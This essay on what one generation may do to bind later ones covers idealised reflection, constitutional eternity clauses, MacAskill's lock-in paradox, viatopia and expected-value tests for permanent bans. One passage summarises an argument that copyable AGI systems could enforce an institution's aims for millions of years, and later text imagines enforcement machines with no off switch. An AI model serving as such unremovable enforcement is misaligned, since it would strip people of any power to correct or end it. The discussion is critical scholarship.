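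The closure case raises a similar problem about how people should reflect. Suppose a loyal subject of the guardians has ten years to think about whether they deserve her obedience. She could spend those years travelling, reading the guardians' critics and arguing with them, or she could meditate in silence on the official philosophy with a teacher who has studied it all his life. She might become a liberal if she travels, but more devoted than ever if she goes on the retreat. Liberals will probably prefer the travels, because she would meet people who disagree with her. The guardians will prefer the retreat, because they think constant argument makes people shallow. Anyone who calls either plan ideal is therefore taking a side in the disagreement that reflection was supposed to settle.

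Someone also has to decide whose reflection counts. Yudkowsky wanted to include all of humanity, not just the programmers, for reasons such as fairness and not being a jerk. Carlsmith argues that these reasons would also favour including AI systems that matter morally, if any already share the world with people. Excluding them merely for not being human would be speciesism, and if having different values were grounds for exclusion, many humans could be excluded too. In the cruelty case, the practice would be unlikely to survive if the victims' idealised wishes counted equally with the citizens', but the citizens have never agreed that the victims should count.

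Even if everyone agreed on the ideal conditions, the actual descendants might dislike the result. Suppose the paperclip makers would all prefer music after a thousand years of careful thought. A neighbour who closed their factories and sent them violins could say that their wiser selves would be grateful, but the paperclip makers could reasonably reply that nobody had asked them. If the neighbour instead waited for them to agree, the justification would depend on their actual choice, and the neighbour would again need a reason to respect it.

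Idealisation is more useful as a check on one's own judgment. If the loyal subject came back devoted from both the travels and the retreat, an outsider would have better reason to think her devotion was not just the product of one way of thinking, and would not have to decide which plan was ideal. If the two plans led to different answers, choosing between them would require a view about what reflection is for, and she and the outsider might disagree about that.

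## What one generation may do to bind or influence later ones

Someone who thinks descendants will become cruel or tyrannical could write a book arguing against cruelty and tyranny, or try to build machines that will punish disobedience for ever. The many options in between differ mostly in how much they leave later people to decide.

### From argument to permanent enforcement

The table ranks six means, starting with the one that leaves later people most free.

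| Means | Example | What later people can do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Argument and example | A book against cruelty, or a society that manages without it | Ignore it |
| Preserving options | Leaving fuel, forests and records intact | Use up whatever they inherit |
| Protecting exit | A treaty that obliges countries to admit emigrants | Withdraw from the treaty |
| Entrenched law | A constitutional clause that parliament may not amend | Reinterpret it, replace the constitution or rebel |
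| Declining to found a settlement | Sending no ship to a distant planet | Send one later, if they still can |
| Permanent enforcement | Machines that stop every forbidden act and have no off switch | Nothing |

Argument is a mild form of influence because later people can ignore it, but ancestors can also make it harder for them to choose differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a form of power over later generations. If a town spends a century building a cathedral, its descendants can stop the work, but they will be left with an unfinished building.

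In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill compares present society to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may soon set hard. Stein, in *What We Owe to the Future, William MacAskill*, reads the book as advice to keep society open to change by later people, who will probably understand more than we do. Doing so can restrict people now, as in Schmidt's example of Germany's Constitutional Court, which rejected the government's climate plans because they left too much of the emissions cuts to the future. Preserving options also preserves bad ones, since later people could use a galaxy's plentiful unused energy to run a great many torture chambers.

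Reason's *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism* reports that MacAskill supports fairly free migration, so that people can leave bad societies for better ones, and charter cities, which are new towns that try out their own laws. The Journal of Democracy's *Can Liberalism Be Saved?* quotes the political philosopher Bryan Garsten, who describes liberal societies as those that "offer refuge from the very people they empower". People today can't make a government in the year 3000 open its borders, but they can avoid setting up a single world government, which would leave emigrants with nowhere to go.

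Declining to found a settlement is hard to place in the ranking. Suppose planners expect an isolated colony to become a prison for the settlers' grandchildren, so they never send the ship. The grandchildren will not exist, so the decision binds none of them, and it is hard to name anyone it wrongs, as in the non-identity problem. But it prevents everything good the colony would have chosen, which a law against prisons would not do. Refusing to pay for the ship is much milder than stopping willing settlers from launching their own, which interferes with people who are alive.

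### When binding later people is paternalism

Paternalism means overriding someone's choice for that person's own good. Bengtson (2019), in *On the Possibility (and Acceptability) of Paternalism towards Future People*, argues that people can treat those not yet born paternalistically if an act meets three conditions:

- It does not prevent the future person from coming into existence.
- The future person could make the choice herself without significant disadvantage.
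- When people act, there is no significant uncertainty about what she will prefer.

Burying radioactive waste now is not paternalism because it fails the second condition. If people today left the decision to their great-grandchildren, some of those descendants might already be ill by the time they made it. A constitutional limit on how much the great-grandchildren may borrow could meet all three conditions, if we can predict that they will want to borrow more. Bengtson says that constitutional policies are paternalistic when people adopt them because they don't trust future people to choose wisely.

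Attempts to bind people in the distant future will rarely count as paternalism, because those people's preferences are too uncertain and a serious effort to steer them would also change who is born. The attempts can still be harmful. Someone who forces a religion on strangers without knowing what they believe may not be a paternalist, but the strangers have grounds for complaint.

Preventing cruelty to third parties is not paternalism, because it protects people other than those it restrains. A law that makes drivers wear seat belts is for the drivers' good, while a law against drunk driving is mainly for everyone else's. A rule against torture likewise protects the victims, and it would have the same purpose even if the torturers enjoyed their work and never regretted it.

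A rule can be paternalistic towards some of the people it affects and not others. A court that refuses to let voters install irremovable guardians is paternalistic towards those it thinks will regret the choice, but not towards their unborn children. In the paperclip case, someone who closes the factories so that the makers will discover the joys of music is a paternalist, while someone who closes them to save the metal for a better use is only acting on a meddling preference.

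### Constitutional clauses that claim to last for ever

Two-thirds of each legislative chamber can amend most of the *Basic Law for the Federal Republic of Germany*, the constitution that West Germany adopted in 1949. But Article 79(3) forbids amendments that affect the division of the country into states, the states' participation in principle in making laws, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20. Article 1 protects human dignity, and Article 20 describes Germany as a democratic and social federal state in which all public authority comes from the people. The drafters had seen the Weimar Republic fall, and the clause resembles Loewenstein's militant democracy but is milder.

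The case for entrenching these principles is stronger for some than for others. A majority that abolished elections or the protection of human dignity would take something from other people, including people not yet born. But if Germans decided they would rather have a single central government, as the French do, it is hard to see whom they would wrong.

Germany's "eternity clause", Article 79(3) of the Basic Law, protects certain principles from amendment, but it binds later generations less tightly than its name suggests. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect, although lawyers disagree about whether that constitution could drop the protected principles. Judges in each generation also decide what the principles mean. In 1970 the Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that allowed secret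 surveillance without letting its targets challenge it in court. The dissenting judges thought Article 79(3) forbade the amendment.

*Towards A Theory of Constitutional Unamendability* sets out a puzzle about any such clause. A later law normally replaces an earlier one of the same rank, so it is unclear why an earlier decision about the constitution should defeat a later one. One answer is that parliament amends the constitution with power the people have delegated to it, and may not use that power to overturn the people's basic decisions. This may explain why the clause binds parliament, but not why Germans in 1949, who never voted on the Basic Law in a referendum, should have more authority over the constitution than Germans in 2049.

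*Democratic revisability and the legitimacy of constitutional entrenchments* argues that no purely procedural answer will work, and that the legitimacy of entrenchment depends partly on what it protects. The history of entrenchment clauses supports this. *Eternity clauses in post-conflict and post-authoritarian constitution-making* points out that drafters have used them to protect secularism in some countries and an official religion in others. The United States Constitution of 1787, which *Dead Hand Constitutionalism* identifies as the first with an unamendable provision, guarantees each state an equal vote in the Senate unless the state agrees to give it up. It also barred any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of slaves.

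Honduras made its limit on presidential terms unamendable. In 2009 the army removed President Manuel Zelaya, who had tried to hold a poll on rewriting the constitution, and the term limit helped to justify the coup. In 2015 the Supreme Court set aside the ban on re-election anyway, and the next president to seek a second term won it.

### The lock-in paradox

MacAskill wants a variety of values to survive so that people can compare them and improve their own. But he doubts this variety would survive if everyone left it alone, because the most aggressive ideology might build the strongest army and suppress the rest. He concludes that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a much more thorough lock-in of values, which he calls the lock-in paradox. His suggestions include protecting free speech and making international rules to stop any one country from becoming too populous.

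This resembles Popper's paradox of tolerance, and neither is a contradiction. For example, a permanent rule requiring elections every five years restricts voters on one point so that they can change many other things.

The practical difficulty is more serious. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, Hanson objects that any central power strong enough to limit competition between nations, or to make the world spend centuries reflecting, could also lock in its own values. He thinks MacAskill overlooks this danger. For example, enforcing the population rule would require somebody to make a very large country split up or have fewer children. Guaranteeing free speech within each country requires much less central power, so Hanson's objection counts less against it.

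Lock-in could also begin without anyone planning it. In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, an October 2025 post from the research organisation Forethought, where he works, MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity". The leaders of a world government might at first be able to secure their power for only ten years. In that time they might find a way to make another twenty very likely, and during those twenty, a way to secure another forty.

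The leaders could stay in power for a very long time without being certain of surviving each period. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later period lasts twice as long as the one before, and the leaders have a 95 per cent chance of surviving each one. They would have about a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and about a 36 per cent chance of surviving twenty, or more than ten million years. The weak point is the assumption that the periods keep doubling, since no real government has come close to achieving this.

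MacAskill thinks good decisions could build on one another in the same way. The country that leads in AI might pause its most advanced work for a month and use that time to decide whether to pause for another. A world convention might write a constitution that lasts only a year, then renegotiate it. Short commitments like these leave more to later decision-makers than a fifty-year pause would.

People who want to stay in power also ask for a little more time. Germany's Enabling Act was temporary, but a parliament with no opposition kept renewing it. A temporary measure is therefore safer if it ends by default and if its opponents can vote on whether to extend it.

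### Whether AI could make enforcement last

Tyrannies usually end because the ruler dies, the soldiers change sides or a stronger neighbour invades. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work people can, might remove the first two causes. People could copy such a system exactly, keep back-ups and replace any copy whose goals had changed. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that if most of the world's economic and military powers set up an institution based on such systems and enabled it to defend itself, it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

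The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are sceptical. Their paper *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026) points out that the argument assumes a "dominant institution" with no military or economic rivals, and that no such institution has ever existed. They see no obvious reason why groups with different values would create one when they already have contracts, elections and legislation to hold each other to their promises. The philosopher Eric Schliesser makes a similar objection in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022), calling it utopian to expect the great powers to reach such an agreement.

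These are good objections to lock-in by treaty, but a conqueror doesn't need a treaty. Schliesser himself notes that most of MacAskill's historical examples of lasting values came from conquest. Hanson's doubts apply to conquerors too. He observes that firms, cities and nations can outlive everyone in them, but that their values often change, and that old software tends to stop working properly. A system that could inspect and repair its own copies might preserve its values better than a city does, though nobody has shown that one could do so for a million years.

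### Viatopia, the long reflection and ordinary liberalism

In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes a broader goal, which he calls a viatopia. This is a halfway stage that puts society on course for one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares people now to lost travellers who don't know where they should end up but can see that it makes sense to climb to higher ground. A viatopia would probably have scientific knowledge, little risk of catastrophe, many futures still open and good ways of deliberating. It would also be stable enough that nobody could easily overturn these arrangements, so the proposal would bind later people to some extent.

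The long reflection, which Ord and MacAskill have promoted, is one form a viatopia could take. Humanity would first make itself safe from disaster, then spend perhaps many centuries debating what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible, such as locking in values or settling other star systems.

Goldstein and Salib call both proposals "faint-hearted" liberalism, because they sound liberal in the abstract but might require illiberal measures. They would rather keep markets and democracy and adapt them as conditions change. Elections let people remove bad rulers without bloodshed, and voters don't need to know the best policy to notice that the present one is failing. Goldstein and Salib expect elections to matter more in the far future, when rulers may live for a very long time and bad policies could become harder to reverse.

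Goldstein and Salib make a similar argument about pluralism. Future societies may contain enhanced humans and many kinds of AI, so there will be more to disagree about and more destructive weapons to fight with. Voting, legislatures and individual rights help such groups to compromise. Open argument may also improve people's values. MacAskill worries that people will avoid moral truths they would rather not hear, but Goldstein and Salib reply that a visionary who retreats to the desert to protect his beliefs may die there without followers, while one who preaches has to listen to objections. They acknowledge that this favours progress only if true ideas spread better than merely catchy ones in open exchange.

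One objection to viatopia starts from MacAskill's formal definition, a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Suppose a small group of well-meaning people could attempt a coup to end democracy. They have a 20 per cent chance of producing a society worth 50 per cent of the maximum, and failure is worth nothing. Keeping liberal institutions would certainly produce a society worth 45 per cent. The coup has an expected value of only 10 per cent, but it offers the only chance of reaching the threshold.

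Goldstein and Salib aren't certain that a viatopian would have to choose the coup, and MacAskill's definition doesn't require it. The definition describes a destination, and a sensible person may accept something slightly short of it to avoid a large risk. But Goldstein and Salib also face a problem, because they favour whichever institutions have the highest expected value. If the plotters had a 95 per cent chance of success, the coup's expected value would be 47.5 per cent, higher than democracy's. Goldstein and Salib could reply that nobody should ever believe such an estimate. People who think later generations have a right to govern themselves would have a reason to oppose the coup even if the estimate were accurate.

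Goldstein and Salib object to the long reflection because liberal societies tend to grow, and growth brings radical change. At 3 per cent a year, an economy becomes more than 360 times larger in two centuries. A society that wanted to finish reflecting before such a change would have to hold back growth, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If the reflection is just the debate that free societies already have, it adds nothing. If a superintelligent AI did the reflecting in an hour, people would have to choose between obeying its conclusions and letting the AI argue for those conclusions like anyone else. Goldstein and Salib regard only the second option as liberal.

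The objection to stopping growth is convincing, but reflection might require pausing only irreversible steps. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 froze territorial claims to a whole continent, and the countries that signed it kept growing. A similar treaty for other star systems would still restrict people who wanted to settle them, so it would need an expiry date or a way for later generations to end it.

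Goldstein and Salib's proposal is weakest when descendants are cruel. They argue that markets serve people's preferences even when everyone is selfish, so the future may be very good even if values are locked in. But the victims of cruelty have no money and no votes. If citizens want what the cruelty produces, an efficient market will supply it more cheaply. A democratic government could ban the practice, but only if enough voters cared about the victims.

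Goldstein and Salib would also limit what later people can change, in order to keep other choices open. They worry that someone could win elections by manufacturing millions of AI voters who share their maker's opinions, and they suggest limits on AI reproduction or on the AI share of the vote. They think many of these rules would need constitutional protection from ordinary majorities.

### Who authorised anyone to do this

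Longtermists, who think that improving the very long-term future should be a moral priority, often write about what "we" should do for all later generations. Schliesser (2023), in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6*, objects that MacAskill and his movement presume to act as humanity's "(partial) legislator" without authority or consent from the living, let alone the unborn. He does not doubt MacAskill's good intentions. MacAskill hopes that open-minded and morally exploratory values will guide the future, but Schliesser thinks real pluralism also means tolerating people who are close-minded and do not want to explore. He borrows Kukathas's idea that being implicated in ends one finds repugnant is very bad, and predicts indignation and political resistance.

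The objection that the unborn have not consented is too broad. No generation can get consent from people who don't exist yet, so if their consent were necessary, every constitution and every decision to use up a coalfield would be illegitimate. The objection that living people have given no mandate is stronger, but its force depends on the means used to influence later generations. Writing a book requires no mandate, and MacAskill has so far mainly written books. Entrenching a law requires at least a lawful and public process for making it. Even a unanimous vote of everyone alive would not be enough to justify permanent enforcement, because later people would have no way to withdraw.

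Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, think longtermism's conflicts with legitimacy and democracy are less clear-cut than they seem. Schliesser is still right that a strict sect may take "keep exploring" as an attack on its way of life. A policy that leaves the sect alone and protects members who want to quit would impose less on it than a campaign to make everyone morally adventurous.

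### Calculating the risk of being wrong

Suppose a generation is thinking of banning something its descendants might do. Let *p* be the chance that the practice is gravely wrong, *H* the harm the ban would prevent if it is, and *C* the cost of the ban if it isn't. One simple test is to bind descendants only if

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

For example, suppose the practice, if gravely wrong, would do 10 units of harm a year for 1,000 years, and a mistaken ban would also do descendants 10 units of harm a year. A permanent ban would then prevent 10,000 units of harm if it is justified and cause 10,000 if it is mistaken. Suppose also that descendants would repeal a mistaken reversible ban after 50 years but keep a justified one for 500. The reversible ban would then prevent 5,000 units of harm if justified and cause 500 if mistaken. The table gives the expected result of each ban.

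| Chance the practice is gravely wrong | Permanent ban | Reversible ban |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −9,000 | −225 |
| 40% | −2,000 | +1,700 |
| 60% | +2,000 | +2,800 |
| 90% | +8,000 | +4,450 |

The permanent ban passes the test only if *p* is above 50 per cent, while the reversible ban passes if *p* is above about 9 per cent. The reversible ban's threshold is lower only because descendants are assumed to drop bad rules sooner than good ones. If they repealed every ban after fifty years, its threshold would also be 50 per cent. Once *p* rises above about 66 per cent, the permanent ban has the better expected result, so people who are confident enough in their own judgement would choose it under this test.

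A sixteenth-century council might have been 99 per cent sure that heresy is gravely wrong because it leads people to damnation. With the same numbers, a law that descendants could repeal scores +4,945 and permanent enforcement scores +9,800. The council would have chosen permanent enforcement, and if it had been able to impose it, everyone alive today would be living under its religion.

The arithmetic is correct, so the problem must be the 99 per cent figure. Suppose ten such councils were each equally sure of a different religion, and no two of these religions could both be true. At most one council would be right, so councils like these are right at most 10 per cent of the time. At 10 per cent, permanent enforcement scores −8,000 and the repealable law scores +50. These scores leave out the people the council would imprison or burn even if its religion were true.

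The council might answer that damnation lasts for ever, so the harm it prevents is infinite and outweighs any doubt. But if a rival religion is true, forcing everyone to join the wrong one could damn them all, so the harm from error is infinite too. A generation that wants to use the test should therefore ask how often equally confident people with similar evidence have been right about that kind of question, rather than rely on how certain it feels.

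### No torture, freedom to leave and power to revise

People today might be as overconfident as the council, so they should make a rule permanent only if its expected benefit would exceed its expected harm even if they are much less reliable than they think. A ban on torturing beings without their consent meets this test. Suppose torture would do 100 units of harm a year and a mistaken ban would do 1, perhaps because the supposed victims felt nothing and descendants gave up a convenience for no reason. Even if there is only a 10 per cent chance that the practice is gravely wrong, a permanent ban has an expected net benefit of 9,100 units over 1,000 years, and the net benefit is positive at any chance above about 1 per cent. A mistaken ban would do more harm in a society that depended on the practice, but that harm would have to be more than eleven times greater before the ban failed the test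 at 10 per cent.

The wording of a permanent ban on cruelty matters. If people in 1800 had permanently forbidden cruelty to "men", later courts might have struggled to protect women or animals. A better rule would let descendants add to the list of protected beings as they learn more about who can suffer.

Mistakes in a permanent rule protecting the freedom to leave would do more harm. If all the engineers on a starship left at the first habitable planet, the remaining passengers might die. A city with a deadly epidemic may need to close its gates for a month. The rule would have to allow short delays for reasons like these without letting a government extend them for life. It also couldn't allow people who leave to take unwilling victims to a place where nobody would interfere.

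The power to revise can be a drawback because people sometimes need to make promises they can't easily take back. Goldstein and Salib describe a model by Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson in which the rich try to prevent a revolution by offering to share their wealth. The poor don't believe them, because the rich could withdraw the offer once the danger had passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise credible, since it is hard to take the vote away again. Such promises would be less credible if a single vote could change anything overnight. Requiring two votes ten years apart for the most important changes would make the promises more credible and still leave the power with later generations.

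The three rules can also conflict, because an unlimited power to revise would let descendants repeal the ban on torture and the freedom to leave, or even give up the power to revise. One solution is to limit that power only where people would use it against others. On the argument about non-consenting victims, self-government never included a right to torture them, so this limit takes away nothing descendants were entitled to. The same is true of denying them a power to rule later generations forever.

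That is a case for entrenched law, which a determined generation could still break. Machines with no off switch might enforce the ban on torture more reliably, but their criteria for which beings can suffer would also be final. If their builders had left somebody out, no one could correct the mistake.
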